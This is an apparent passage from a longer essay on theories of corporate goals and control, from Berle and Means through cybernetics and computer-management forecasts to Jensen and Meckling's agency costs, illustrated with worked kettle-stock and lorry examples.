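In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that the owners of America's largest companies had mostly lost control of them. *Berle and Means revisited* (Mizruchi, 2004) explains that they worried about American democracy as well as the shareholders' money, because a powerful class of professional managers felt little pressure from stockholders or the wider public.

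Means (1931) had set out the figures a year earlier in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*. He first divided the ordinary idea of ownership into interest and power. An owner normally has an interest in a business, because he expects to benefit from it, and power over it. But when a child inherits a factory, the child has the interest and a guardian has the power. Means called the people with the main powers over a company "the control", and identified them by asking who could in practice choose its board of directors.

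Ownership and control were still together at the Ford Motor Company, where Henry Ford and his family owned all the shares. In other companies a group held more than half of the shares, or held far fewer and kept control through a legal device. The Van Sweringen brothers used a pyramid, in which one company owns a controlling share of another, which owns a controlling share of the next, and so on. With less than $20 million they controlled eight large railroads that had more than $2 billion in assets. Elsewhere a shareholder with well under half the votes could dominate a company because everyone else's holding was tiny. Where even the largest holding was too small for that, Means concluded that the managers were in control.

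The Pennsylvania Railroad's largest shareholder at the end of 1929 was its employees' provident and loan association, with 0.34% of the stock. The twenty largest shareholders together held 2.7%, and no director held as much as 0.1%. A shareholder in such a company could skip the annual election, attend and cast a vote too small to matter, or sign a proxy that let a committee vote on his behalf. Since the managers appointed the committee, they could practically name their own successors. Means found the closest parallel in the Catholic Church, where the pope chooses the cardinals and the cardinals choose the next pope.

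Means then classified the 200 largest American corporations outside finance. They were 42 railroads, 52 public utilities and 106 industrial companies, and they held nearly half of the country's non-financial corporate wealth.

| Basis of ultimate control, end of 1929 | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 44% | 58% |
| Legal device | 21% | 22% |
| Minority shareholding | 23% | 14% |
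| Majority shareholding | 5% | 2% |
| Almost complete ownership | 6% | 4% |
| Receiver | 1% | negligible |

The 44% refers to ultimate control. If railroad A had a dominant minority stake in railroad B, and A's own managers controlled A, Means counted both railroads as under management control, even though B had a powerful shareholder. He had reasonably reliable information on just under two-thirds of the companies and classified some of the rest by what he called "street knowledge".

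The boundary between minority and management control was also partly a matter of judgement. Means put it at roughly 20% of the votes, but he usually treated control as shared where the largest holding was between 5% and 20%. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who had 14.5% of Standard Oil of Indiana, won enough votes to remove its chairman, whom the whole board supported. A holding of that size could evidently be decisive, at least for an owner like Rockefeller.

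None of this shows what managers did with their freedom. Stigler and Friedland (1983), in *The Literature of Economics*, examined that question using data available to economists in the 1930s. If managers were running companies for their own benefit, the companies they controlled should have earned lower profits or paid their executives more. Stigler and Friedland found no convincing sign of either, though mistakes in classifying which companies managers controlled would tend to hide a real difference. Even so, people had been repeating the claim for decades with very little evidence about managers' behaviour.

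Historians have also questioned how far ownership and control had separated. Cheffins and Bank (2011) surveyed their work in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* and concluded that the separation was never uniform but remains a fair starting point for describing large American companies. That seems right if "separation" means only that shareholders had little say, since managers whom no shareholder can dismiss may still pursue profit.

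### A person's motives and the purposes of a role

Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, was more interested in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) in why people below the board cooperated than in who chose the board. As Mano explains, Barnard started from individuals who try to satisfy their own needs and run into limits, especially physical ones. They join with others because they can get more satisfaction together than separately.

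Barnard distinguished people's own motives for joining an organisation from the purpose they adopt in their roles, and he thought that everyone in an organisation has both. A telephone lineman, for instance, may work to pay his rent and because he likes his crew. When he is up a pole, he asks which repair will restore service soonest, and he can answer competently without privately caring whether any subscriber gets through. The company's purpose affects him personally only through the job's burdens and benefits.

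Executives must therefore keep offering each person enough pay, standing or companionship to make contributing worthwhile. Their authority is also limited. The economist Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, quotes Barnard's principle that executives in good organisations do not issue orders that people cannot or will not obey.

On this account, the haulage company's drivers can dread each merger and still carry it out properly. A gap between what a firm pursues and what its members want is ordinary, and explaining it doesn't require a group mind. But Barnard also made it part of an executive's job to formulate the common purpose, so the purpose might still be the personal aim of someone at the top.

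### Simon's constraints

Herbert Simon, a political scientist who would later write about computers in management, built on Barnard in his 1947 book on administrative behaviour. He broke each decision into its premises, the facts and values from which someone reasons to a choice. Simonsen, in *Simon, Administrative Behavior*, describes Simon's example of a park foreman who must choose between cutting grass, planting, maintaining roads and clearing up. The foreman's factual premises are budgets, methods and unit costs. His value premises are standards of appearance, cleanliness and usefulness for recreation, which come from the legislature and society. He doesn't have to care about neat lawns himself, since he only needs to reason from the standard he has been given.

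These premises form a chain. TheorizeIt's summary of the theory, *Administrative behavior, theory of*, notes that each goal is an end for the activities below it and a means to the goals above it. The city wants a park that people will use, so the foreman aims for short grass, and the man with the mower therefore aims for a sharp blade. Evidence can show whether a sharper blade cuts better, but only an order or an agreement can settle whether the city should want a park.

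*Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) lists three ways Simon thought supervisors could influence workers: formal authority, training and loyalty to the organisation. Loyalty complicates Barnard's distinction because a premise of someone's job can become one of his own motives. Someone who has spent twenty years in a parks department, for example, may come to care about lawns.

Simon returned to organisational goals in a 1964 paper. According to *Microfoundations of Organizational Goals* (Linder and Foss, 2018), his solution was to break an organisation's goals down into constraints on people in their roles. These constraints are only indirectly connected to anyone's personal reasons for taking the job.

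Simon's illustration was a problem about choosing a diet, such as the one a hospital kitchen faces. The cook must provide each patient with at least 2,000 calories and 60 grams of protein a day as cheaply as possible. Suppose that the cheapest acceptable menu costs £2, and that it would cost less if patients needed less protein. Then 60 grams is also the most protein that £2 can buy while still providing the calories. A dietitian told to provide as much protein as possible for £2 would therefore arrive at a menu with the same cost and the same protein. The cook would call cheapness the goal and protein a constraint, while the dietitian would call protein the goal and cost a constraint.

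Simon concluded that it is more accurate to call the whole set of requirements the goal than to call any one of them the goal. In a large firm, different people usually supply different requirements. A production planner may work within an overtime limit from the personnel office, a delivery date from sales and a safety rule from the government. He might never think about profit, although whoever set the overtime limit probably did. No one, including the planner, needs to have the whole set as a personal aim.

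Simon's account makes it easy to see how a firm could have an operative goal that is nobody's own. But many different courses of action can satisfy the same constraints, so an outsider who knows all the constraints may still be unable to predict what the firm will do. The account also does little to explain where the constraints come from when the people who set them disagree.

### Cyert and March on bargaining

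Richard Cyert and James March, Simon's colleagues at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, made disagreement central to *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). According to Gibbons, who was March's student, Simon was mainly concerned with how an organisation could cope with its members' limited powers of reasoning, while March was mainly concerned with how it could cope with their conflicting interests. Cyert and March started from the statement that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not".

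They described the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and other participants who want different things from it. Paying these people does not make them agree on what the firm should do, so they bargain, and much of what they offer one another is promises about policy. Gibbons imagines a business school dean who wins a working majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy over finance. That promise also changes what the school will pursue, so bargaining helps to create the firm's goals as well as divide its money.

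Nobody could run a business while renegotiating everything each week, so budgets, job descriptions and precedents keep the bargains in place until someone has a strong reason to reopen them. They also contain the targets that departments work to. INFLIBNET's *Organisational Goals*, a teaching text, lists the five kinds of target that Cyert and March described: production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. The production department tries to meet its own target, and top managers try to reconcile it with the others.

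Each target is an aspiration level, a result that people will accept as good enough. They raise it after successes and lower it after failures. Management researchers still use the idea, and Aguilera (2023) reports that they usually define an organisational goal as an aspiration level on a measurable outcome.

Targets can conflict, and Cyert and March thought that firms mostly handle this by attending to one at a time. When a firm misses its sales target, people look for more sales until the problem is no longer urgent, and then they may turn to a shortage of cash. The conflict stays unresolved, but it rarely becomes acute because nobody has to consider all the targets together. *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, a study using computational experiments, suggests a reason for working this way. Simulated organisations that had to meet many weakly related performance measures at once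 struggled to find any change that improved every measure. Working on a few goals at a time helped them make progress again.

Firms also have what Cyert and March called slack, which is whatever participants receive beyond the minimum that would keep them in the coalition, such as a generous travel budget or a few more staff than the work requires. Slack builds up in good years, when managers can settle quarrels by giving both sides some of what they want. In bad years the firm can cut it without losing anyone essential.

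### A quarrel over kettles

A hypothetical company sells 1,000 kettles a week, each costing £10 to make. The sales manager wants twelve weeks' stock, costing £120,000, so that he never has to turn a shop away. The finance manager wants only four weeks' stock, costing £40,000, because the company borrows to pay for every kettle in the warehouse.

The sales manager and the finance manager both bias the information they give. The sales manager forecasts 1,300 kettles a week, and the finance manager, who knows him, quietly takes off 300. Cyert and March expected managers to bias information like this and colleagues to allow for it.

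After some argument, the sales manager and the finance manager agree to hold six weeks' stock for most of the year, falling to four weeks' on 31 December, when the accountants draw up the balance sheet. The finance manager gets a respectable figure to show the bank, and the sales manager doesn't have to work with only four weeks' stock all year.

The factory now has to bring the stock down from 6,000 kettles to 4,000 in December. Shops buy 4,000 during those four weeks, so it can make only 2,000, half its normal output. In the four weeks of January it has to make 6,000 to restore the stock, and the company pays for overtime. Nobody wanted an idle December or an exhausting January, and the production manager had hoped to make 1,000 kettles every week.

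Attending to one goal at a time helps keep the arrangement going. People think about the balance sheet in December and about shops by January, so nobody weighs the cost of the overtime against the benefit of the better balance sheet. Slack can also hide the problem. If the company has a very good year and the bank stops asking questions, the company may let the stock drift up to nine weeks, and the two managers will have less to argue about.

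An outsider who had watched the company for a few years could predict the December slowdown by assuming that the company wants its warehouse half empty at Christmas. The prediction would probably still work after both managers retired, as long as their successors inherited the same budget rules. But its success would not show that the company, or anyone in it, wants this.

Cyert and March also tried out their ideas in computer programs. In 1959, with the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, they published a simulation of two competing firms (Cyert, March and Feigenbaum (1959), in *Models in a Behavioral Theory of the Firm*). Each simulated firm forecasts its rival's behaviour, demand and its own costs, then checks whether the resulting plan meets its profit target. If it does not, the program looks for cost savings, then reconsiders the demand forecast, and lowers the target only if both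 fail. The program contains no managers with private wishes, so its behaviour comes entirely from the routines. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* later used the version in the 1963 book to compare firms that differed in a single routine, such as how they changed prices when their goals conflicted, and to trace the effects on profits and market shares. These simulations show that routines could produce recognisable business behaviour, but not how much of it they do produce in real firms.

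### Galbraith's specialists

The Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith revived Berle and Means's argument in *The New Industrial State* (1967). He thought power in the largest companies had moved further down than they had supposed, to the engineers, planners, market researchers and other specialists whose knowledge any big decision requires. He called these specialists the technostructure. A new car takes years and a great deal of money to develop, and by the time the plans reach the board, no director knows enough to overrule the groups that drew them up.

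According to Galbraith, these specialists want above all to be left alone. A company that loses money must turn to its bankers, and its shareholders begin to ask questions. The specialists therefore try to secure enough profit to pay a steady dividend and finance new investment. Once they have it, they steer the company towards growth in sales, because a growing company has more jobs and promotions for people like them. In Simon's terms, profit is a constraint they must satisfy while pursuing as much growth as they can.

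The main criticism, from the economist Robert Solow and others, is that companies have less freedom than this to give up profit for growth. If managers expand into businesses that earn too little, the share price should fall, and an outsider can then buy the shares cheaply and replace the managers. Profitable companies also tend to grow, so the growth of large firms does not by itself show that anyone prefers growth to profit. Stigler and Friedland did not find lower profits under management control, which also counts against Galbraith, although their data came from an earlier period.

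The threat of a takeover restrains managers more at some companies than at others. Means had described how a minority of shareholders threw out the managers of the Childs restaurant chain, who had become unpopular for allegedly trying to turn customers into vegetarians. But he thought no outsider could in practice buy a majority of General Motors. Managers of the very largest companies, the ones Galbraith had in mind, may therefore have had some room to favour growth, though probably less than he believed.

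Galbraith also assumed that the specialists broadly agree. Cyert and March would have expected the engineers to want a better car, the accountants a cheaper one and the sales staff a new model every year. All of them may welcome promotions and still disagree about which factory to build.

### Captured goals and goals that no member holds

In Galbraith's account, a company pursues growth because its specialists want growth. Berle and Means similarly feared that managers would use companies for their own purposes. If either account is right, insiders have set the firm's operative goal to suit themselves. This may be bad for shareholders or the public, but it gives no reason to think the firm has a goal of its own, because some of its members consciously hold the goal it pursues.

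The idle December at the kettle company was different because none of the managers wanted it or benefited from it. It resulted from a bargain that each side found tolerable and from rules that kept the bargain in force. People who say that a corporation has "a mind of its own" often cite self-serving executives and unwanted results like this one together, as though evidence of one were evidence of the other.

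Changing the managers while keeping the rules would help show whether the insiders' wishes or the rules are driving the firm. New managers with different wishes should soon take the firm in a different direction if wishes are driving it, but they will probably do much what their predecessors did if the rules are. The haulage company looks more like a firm driven by its rules, because its chief executive already thinks the buying has gone too far, yet it continues.

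A company may produce a result that nobody in it wants without having that result as a goal. The December slowdown would stop if someone deleted one line of the budget, and nothing in the company would bring it back. The haulage company's growth might be harder to stop. Suppose its directors abolish the acquisitions budget but keep the bonuses for turnover. Depot managers may then cut prices to win contracts from rivals that the company can no longer buy. Although each manager wants only his bonus, the company as a whole would keep growing by another means.

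## The firm as a control system, and predictions of management by computer, 1948 to 1972

A firm that finds another way to grow when someone blocks its first resembles a steam engine with a governor. When a heavy load slows the engine, the governor lets in more steam, and the engine returns to roughly its old speed. In the late 1940s this kind of self-correction became the central idea of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

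The correction depends on feedback, in which a system compares its present state with a target and acts to reduce the difference. In *Cybernetics*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948) illustrated feedback with the example of picking up a pencil. A person doesn't decide which muscles to move. The hand moves so as to reduce, at each stage, how far the pencil is from being picked up, and the nervous system needs a continual report of how far that is.

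### Feedback in a warehouse

The kettle company could control its stock in the same way. Suppose it wants 6,000 kettles in the warehouse and has been making and selling 1,000 a week. Every Monday the planner schedules 1,000 kettles plus half of any shortfall in the stock. Then sales rise to 1,200 a week and stay there. After the first week the stock is down to 5,800, so he schedules 1,100 for the second, and the stock falls to 5,700. He schedules 1,150 for the third week and 1,175 for the fourth. Output approaches 1,200, and the stock settles near 5,600. The planner has met the new demand without forecasting it or knowing why people want more kettles, though the stock will stay about 400 below its target until he raises his basic figure of 1,000.

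A more impatient planner might try to make up the whole shortfall every week. With up-to-date figures this works well, since output reaches 1,200 in the second week and the stock stays at 5,800. But if the stock figures reach him a week late, he keeps ordering extra kettles after the stock has begun to recover, and cuts back too late. Customers buy a steady 1,200 a week, but weekly output runs 1,000, 1,000, 1,200, 1,400, 1,400, 1,200 and repeats this cycle for as long as he keeps to his rule. Same-day reports like LEO's were useful partly because they shortened such delays. Herbert Simon had studied production rules of this kind in a 1952 paper in *Econometrica*, using the theory engineers had developed for servomechanisms, devices that steer themselves by feedback.

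An engineer could say that the company has the goal of holding 6,000 kettles and mean only that the planner's rule pushes the stock back towards that number. Wiener and two colleagues, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow, had proposed roughly this account of purpose in 1943. The definition is so broad that even a thermostat has a purpose. But it still provides a test for whether a firm literally has a goal, which is that the firm measures a quantity, has a target for it, and acts to reduce the gap. The regular six-week cycle in output fails this test because nobody measures the cycle and nothing in the company would restore it if it stopped.

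### Machines of flesh and blood

Feedback explains how a system reaches a target, but someone still has to choose the target well. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) told of an engineer who bought an expensive player-piano because he loved the mechanism and had no particular interest in the music. Wiener thought Americans had plenty of know-how but very little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be.

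Wiener expected this to matter more as people handed decisions to machines. A decision-making machine that cannot learn will follow its instructions literally, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story. A father wishes on the paw for two hundred pounds, and a man from his son's employer brings him that sum as compensation for the son's death at the factory. A machine that can learn is dangerous in another way, because it need not make the decisions its owners would have made. In Wiener's example, a chess machine can safely learn new tactics if its builders fix the rules of chess as constraints. If it merely has a tendency to follow the rules, learning may turn it without warning into a machine that does something else.

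Wiener then extended the warning to organisations. In his 1954 revision of the text, he wrote that when an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", they are parts of a machine, and it hardly matters that they are alive. He counted government bureaus, large laboratories, armies and corporations among these "machines of flesh and blood", and thought that people who entrust a decision to one of them need to be as careful about the question they ask as they would be with a computer.

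It might not matter whether a firm's components are people or programs. If a clerk applies a credit limit to every order exactly as a program would, replacing him with the program changes the speed and cost of the work, but not which orders go out or how much damage a foolish limit does.

The argument holds only to the extent that people work like this. Prony's human calculators came close, but the clerk who quietly let the grocer's December order through was using knowledge that nobody had put into his instructions. Most firms use people in both ways, often the same people on the same day. Wiener is therefore best read as describing a way of using people that a company can practise to a greater or lesser degree, rather than as claiming that every corporation is entirely a machine.

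Wiener called the genie that grants wishes too literally or too freely a "unifying figure of speech for a whole corporation". He did not say that corporations themselves have wishes. He took a similar view of a machine for governing states, which the Dominican friar Dubarle had imagined in a review of *Cybernetics*. The machine would collect data on production, markets and opinion and work out the state's best move. Wiener thought it far too crude to take control by itself. He feared the people who might use it to control everyone else, and political leaders who might govern just as mechanically without it.

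### How many responses a controller needs

The kettle planner watches a single number, but managers usually face many kinds of trouble at once. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out how many different responses a controller needs, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He called his result the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of possibilities that someone can tell apart. The Cybernetics Society includes his most picturesque wording in its collection of his sayings: "only variety can destroy variety". In its simple form the law is

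distinct outcomes ≥ disturbances ÷ responses.

Suppose a chain of shops may order anything from 0 to 15 extra pallets of kettles on a given day, which makes 16 possible disturbances. With the company's lorries, the dispatcher can send 0, 4, 8 or 12 extra pallets, so he has 4 responses. If he sends the largest load that does not exceed the order, the shops end up 0, 1, 2 or 3 pallets short. That makes 4 outcomes, which is the 16 disturbances divided by the 4 responses.

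No rule can reduce the number of possible outcomes below 4. With 4 loads for 16 possible orders, the dispatcher must use at least one load for 4 or more different orders, and each of those orders leaves a different shortfall or surplus. To get the same outcome every day, he would need 16 different loads. Engineers often write the law in logarithms, so that division becomes subtraction. The 16 orders are 4 bits of variety and the 4 loads are 2 bits, which leaves at least 2 bits in the outcome.

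The proof assumes that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, but often they lead to the same one. If the shops accept any delivery up to 3 pallets short, the 16 orders amount to only 4 kinds of order, and the dispatcher already has complete control of what matters to the shops.

Ashby's inequality counts only the disturbances that would change the outcome. A controller therefore doesn't have to be as complicated as the thing it controls, with a response for each of its internal states, although people sometimes read the law that way. For example, much can happen inside a chain of shops without changing the number of pallets it needs. Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* explains that Ashby discussed very large systems that someone must regulate without ever knowing them completely.

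A controller can also rely on buffers. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a reason to doubt that only variety can destroy variety: a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements still finds food and avoids poisons in quite complex surroundings. At the kettle company, 15 spare pallets at the shops would cover any of the day's orders, and the dispatcher would not have to act until the pallets needed replacing.

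A head office of fifty people can therefore make sure that no depot in a firm of 20,000 exceeds its budget. But to give every customer with an unusual problem a suitable answer, it must leave many of the answers to people nearer the customer.

### Would middle managers disappear?

In 1958 American companies were hiring more middle managers as they grew and let divisions make their own decisions. That November, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted in the *Harvard Business Review* that the trend would reverse by the 1980s. They used the new term "information technology" for fast computers, mathematical methods of decision-making, and programs that would simulate higher-order thinking.

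Leavitt and Whisler expected these techniques to do to middle managers what time-and-motion study had done to factory workers. Specialists would plan the work, and many middle-management jobs would become more routine and lose pay and status. A few middle managers would move up into an enlarged top group. Companies had decentralised partly because head offices could not handle all the information, so once computers could handle it, senior managers would take decisions back. Leavitt and Whisler thought the line between top and middle management would become as hard to cross as the one between hourly workers and their supervisors.

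Researchers were still arguing about centralisation twelve years later. Zannetos and Sertel (1970), in *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures*, found the full range of arguments in the literature, with Leavitt and Whisler among those who expected computers to centralise firms. Computers could support either centralisation or decentralisation, because a head office could use sales figures to overrule a branch, and the branch manager could use the same figures to act without waiting for the head office.

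Large cuts in middle management did come in the 1980s. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (1993) cites a 1988 estimate that information technology had eliminated almost a third of American middle-management jobs, or about two million. It also cites a forecast from the same year, by the management writer Peter Drucker, that more than 60% would go in the following decade. But in the earlier studies it reviewed, computers sometimes reduced the number of middle managers and sometimes increased it. The result seemed to depend largely on who controlled both computing and the wider organisation. Senior managers with that control tended to use computers to cut the middle ranks, while middle managers who had it used them to add to their own numbers.

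*Middle Management Downsizing* also starts from inconsistent findings, although nearly all of the thousand largest American companies claimed to have downsized since the early 1980s. Companies had other reasons to cut managers in those years, such as foreign competition and the threat of takeover, so the cuts alone do not show that computers caused them. Leavitt and Whisler were right that middle managers were vulnerable, but less right to assume that the technology would cause the cuts no matter who controlled it. The evidence that decisions moved to the top is weaker still.

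### Simon on machines as managers

In a 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", Simon looked ahead to 1985. He wrote the same year that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the passage in his study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on past AI forecasts.

People usually quote that sentence alone. As Muehlhauser points out, the sentences around it are about comparative advantage, the principle that work should go to whoever is relatively best at it. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or settle 2 complaints in an hour, while a clerk can process 10 invoices or settle 1 complaint. The machine is faster at both. But in the time it takes to settle one complaint, the machine could process 50 invoices, while the clerk could process only 10. As long as machine time is scarce, the clerk should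 handle complaints.

Simon expected people to keep jobs that involved rough or unpredictable surroundings, some unusual problems, and dealing with others face to face. In the essay on the corporation, he wrote that people's greatest remaining advantages were their flexibility in solving problems, their flexible use of hands and senses, and their ability to walk over rough ground. He expected them to do less of an organisation's daily work and to spend more time maintaining the system that did it.

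The claim about capability was wrong, since no machine in 1980 could do all the work that a person could. The claim about jobs was more accurate, and Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the essay's predictions had held up remarkably well. He gave an economic reason as well as a technical one. Companies usually redesign work to suit a machine, and it pays to build a machine that does a narrow, well-defined job cheaply. People then move into tasks that need judgement or movement through physical surroundings.

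Langlois was comparing the forecast with the computers of 2002. The argument also weakens as machine time gets cheaper, because a firm that can afford a second machine for complaints has less reason to employ the clerk. Nor does comparative advantage predict his wage. *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a short RAND Corporation paper, had already suggested that the choice between people and computers would come to depend less on feasibility than on the economic and other consequences.

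The answer also depended on what counted as automating management. *Will Management Be Automated By 1975*, an opinion piece in *Management Science*, answered yes if automation meant using planning systems and mathematics beyond arithmetic, buying the latest machines and reacting quickly to customers. By that definition, a company could automate its management without dismissing any managers. Computers took over much of the calculation, but people in the firms Simon was writing about still decided what their companies should pursue.

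### Beer's brain of the firm

According to the notes in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, Ashby influenced both Simon and the British consultant Stafford Beer. Beer was more interested in what any organisation must be able to do to survive than in which jobs computers would take. In *Brain of the Firm* (1972) he used the human nervous system as a model and described five functions, which he called Systems One to Five.

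System One is the operating units, such as the kettle company's factory and warehouse, each with its own management. System Two keeps the units from disturbing one another, for example through a shared schedule that stops late stock figures from causing swings in the factory's output. System Three manages current operations as a whole, allocating money and staff and checking what the units are doing. System Four tracks outside conditions and likely changes, and would detect a shift among customers from kettles to coffee machines. System Five settles conflicts between Three's work to improve today's business and Four's work to prepare for a different one, and decides what sort of company this is.

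These are functions, not departments, so the same person may plan next week's deliveries in the morning and worry about coffee machines in the afternoon. Beer also thought the pattern repeats at each level, so the factory needs all five functions of its own.

Ashby's law explains why Beer wanted so much independence for the lower levels. A board cannot respond separately to everything that happens in a factory, so factory managers must deal with most of it themselves and pass up only what they cannot handle. In 1971 Salvador Allende's government in Chile asked Beer to design a system for managing its nationalised industries, which gave him a chance to try this on a national scale. The military coup of 1973 ended the project before anyone could judge the complete design.

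The model is most useful for finding what a company lacks. For example, a firm with an efficient System Three but hardly any System Four may make excellent kettles and fail to notice that demand for them is falling. The model is less useful for prediction, because someone determined to find the five functions in a company can usually match each one to an existing committee.

In his later work Beer often repeated that the purpose of a system is what it does. He meant that to understand an organisation, people should start from its behaviour instead of its stated intentions. This is sensible as a warning against taking official goals at face value. If a complaints department has spent ten years wearing customers down until they give up, an outsider can learn very little about it from its motto about service.

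Taken literally, the saying is wrong, because every system has many effects that nobody and nothing is aiming at. Firefighters, for example, ruin carpets when they put out house fires. The dispatcher who can choose from only four lorry loads leaves the shops 3 pallets short whenever they order 3, 7, 11 or 15, and four responses are too few to prevent every such failure. Calling these shortages the purpose of the deliveries would confuse the system's limits with its goal.

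Feedback is a better test of a goal than outcomes alone. Someone could give the dispatcher a smaller lorry and see whether he uses it to fill the gaps. If he does, he was trying to deliver the full order. In the complaints department, managers might introduce a simpler form, and the staff might respond by demanding more evidence until as many customers gave up as before. That would be much stronger evidence of an operative goal than the original number of abandoned complaints. An outcome that persists because managers know about it and do not mind is harder to classify. They may not be pursuing it, but they are at least willing to accept it for the sake of their other goals.

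### Procedures that leave nobody answerable

Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, revived Beer's ideas in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). The book examines decisions that seem to come from an organisation but not from anyone in it. One cause is what Davies called an accountability sink, a procedure that takes a decision away from the people who deal with its consequences and keeps complaints from reaching those who could change it.

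One of his examples comes from Schiphol airport in Amsterdam, where 440 ground squirrels arrived in 1999 without the right papers. Staff of the airline KLM put them through a shredder. The staff could say they were following the rules, which required the animals' destruction, and whoever wrote the rules had presumably not been thinking of several hundred live squirrels. KLM apologised, but it was hard to find anyone who had considered the case and decided it was right.

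Davies's idea connects Wiener's point about people as parts to the need for feedback. The employee at the counter sees that something has gone wrong but can't correct it, while the manager who could correct it sees only a report that staff followed the procedure. Similarly, a planner at the kettle company who never received the warehouse's stock figures would carry on with the same schedule.

Firms still have good reasons to limit discretion. A clerk who may raise anyone's credit limit can favor his relatives. A fixed rule prevents this, and it also protects customers from the clerk's prejudices and the clerk from customers' anger. The rule need not become an accountability sink if customers can reach someone with the authority to make exceptions, and if those exceptions lead someone to review the rule.

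The grocer whose December order the computer rejects may have no such person to contact. If he buys elsewhere, the firm records a lost account but no bad debt, so its credit department may count the rejection as a success.

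## Economists treat the firm as a set of contracts, from 1972

A credit department that counts the loss of a grocer as a success is doing what its own targets reward. From the early 1970s, a group of American economists tried to explain whole firms this way, by asking what each person gains or loses under the terms he works on. Some concluded that the firm itself has no goals. They make the strongest case against treating a firm as an agent, because they can explain much of the behaviour that makes people think it is one.

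### Loading a lorry

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people bring an activity inside a firm when giving orders costs less than making deals in a market. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz objected in 1972 that the employer's authority is an illusion. An employer can fire or sue a worker whose work he dislikes, much as a shopper can stop buying from a grocer or sue him over bad food. They thought the firm exists because of team production, in which people make something together and nobody can tell from the result how much each contributed.

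Suppose two men at the haulage company load 30 crates an hour when both work hard, and the company pays them £1 a crate, split equally. If one slacks, the total drops by 6 crates, but he loses only £3 because his partner bears the other half. If resting is worth £4 to him, he is better off slacking whatever his partner does. When both slack, each loses £6 of pay for £4 worth of rest, so both are worse off than if both had worked hard.

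Someone could watch the loaders and pay each according to his effort, but the watcher may slack too. Alchian and Demsetz proposed letting the watcher keep whatever money is left after everyone else is paid, so that he loses money when he misses slacking. They saw the owner of a traditional capitalist firm as this watcher. He has a separate contract with each member of the team, can renegotiate any one contract without changing the others, and can sell his position to someone else.

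### The firm as a legal fiction

Jensen and Meckling, two economists at the University of Rochester, thought this put too much weight on teamwork. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), they pointed out that a firm also has contracts with suppliers, customers and lenders, who are not on any team. They called the firm a "legal fiction" that serves as a nexus, or connecting point, for contracts among people, and said the same of universities, hospitals, cities and the federal government.

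On this view, asking what a firm's objective should be, or whether it has social responsibilities, is already a mistake. Jensen and Meckling compared the behaviour of a firm to that of a market, where people with conflicting aims reach an equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. They noted that we seldom think of the wheat market as a person, but often think of organisations as having motives and intentions. If a good harvest halves the price of wheat and ruins many farmers, nobody thinks the market intended to ruin them.

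The comparison lets this school explain bad collective outcomes without assuming a collective mind. The two loaders end up poorer because of how they share their pay. The kettle company's idle December can be explained the same way, since each manager did as well as he could under the budget rules. Cyert and March had also described the firm as a set of bargains, but Jensen and Meckling kept the traditional assumption that every individual maximises his own satisfaction.

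A weakness of this argument is that most of the contracts are not between individuals. The kettle planner has a contract with the company but none with its bank or its customers. The company can be a party to these contracts only because the law already lets it own property and make promises, so the theory cannot account for the firm with contracts alone. But these legal powers, which Sutton's Hospital also had, are far from enough to show that the firm has goals.

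Many firms also differ from the wheat market in having a budget, a board, and people who compare total output with a plan and order corrections. A contract theorist would reply that each director corrects the firm's course for the sake of his own fees and reputation. That may well be true, but the directors could still be steering the firm together towards a target.

The theory is difficult to test against cases because Jensen and Meckling counted implicit contracts as well as explicit ones. It would explain the haulage company well if growth stopped as soon as nobody's pay or prospects depended on it. But if the company kept growing, a theorist could propose some unwritten understanding that still rewarded growth. Jensen and Meckling conceded that their definition of the firm has little substantive content, but valued it for directing attention to why people agree to particular terms and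 what follows from them.

### Agency costs

The most useful of those questions concerned the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates work to an agent but cannot observe everything the agent does, so it is difficult to get the agent to serve the principal's interests. "Agent" has a narrower meaning here than in "group agent". Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on guaranteeing his own good behaviour (which they called bonding), and the residual loss, which arises because the agent's decisions still differ from the best ones for the principal.

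Their main example was an owner who sells some of his shares and stays on as manager. If he keeps 95% of the shares, each dollar the company spends on thick carpets or favours for his friends costs him 95 cents, so he spends a little more on them than he did as sole owner.

An example with a larger sale shows the effect more clearly. The company would be worth £1 million if its owner spent nothing on such comforts, and each pound he spends on them lowers its value by a pound. His enjoyment, in thousands of pounds, is 20 times the square root of his spending in thousands, so £100,000 of comforts is worth £200,000 to him and £400,000 is worth £400,000. As sole owner he stops at £100,000, where the last pound brings him a pound's worth of enjoyment, and the company is worth £900,000.

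After he sells half the shares, each pound the company spends on his comforts costs him only 50p. He therefore keeps spending until the last pound is worth only 50p to him, which happens at £400,000, and the company's value falls to £600,000. Buyers who expect this pay £300,000 for their half instead of £450,000. The seller ends up with £600,000 in cash and shares, so he bears the whole £300,000 fall in the company's value. Jensen and Meckling proved that this holds in general. The extra comforts are worth £200,000 to him, so he is £100,000 worse off.

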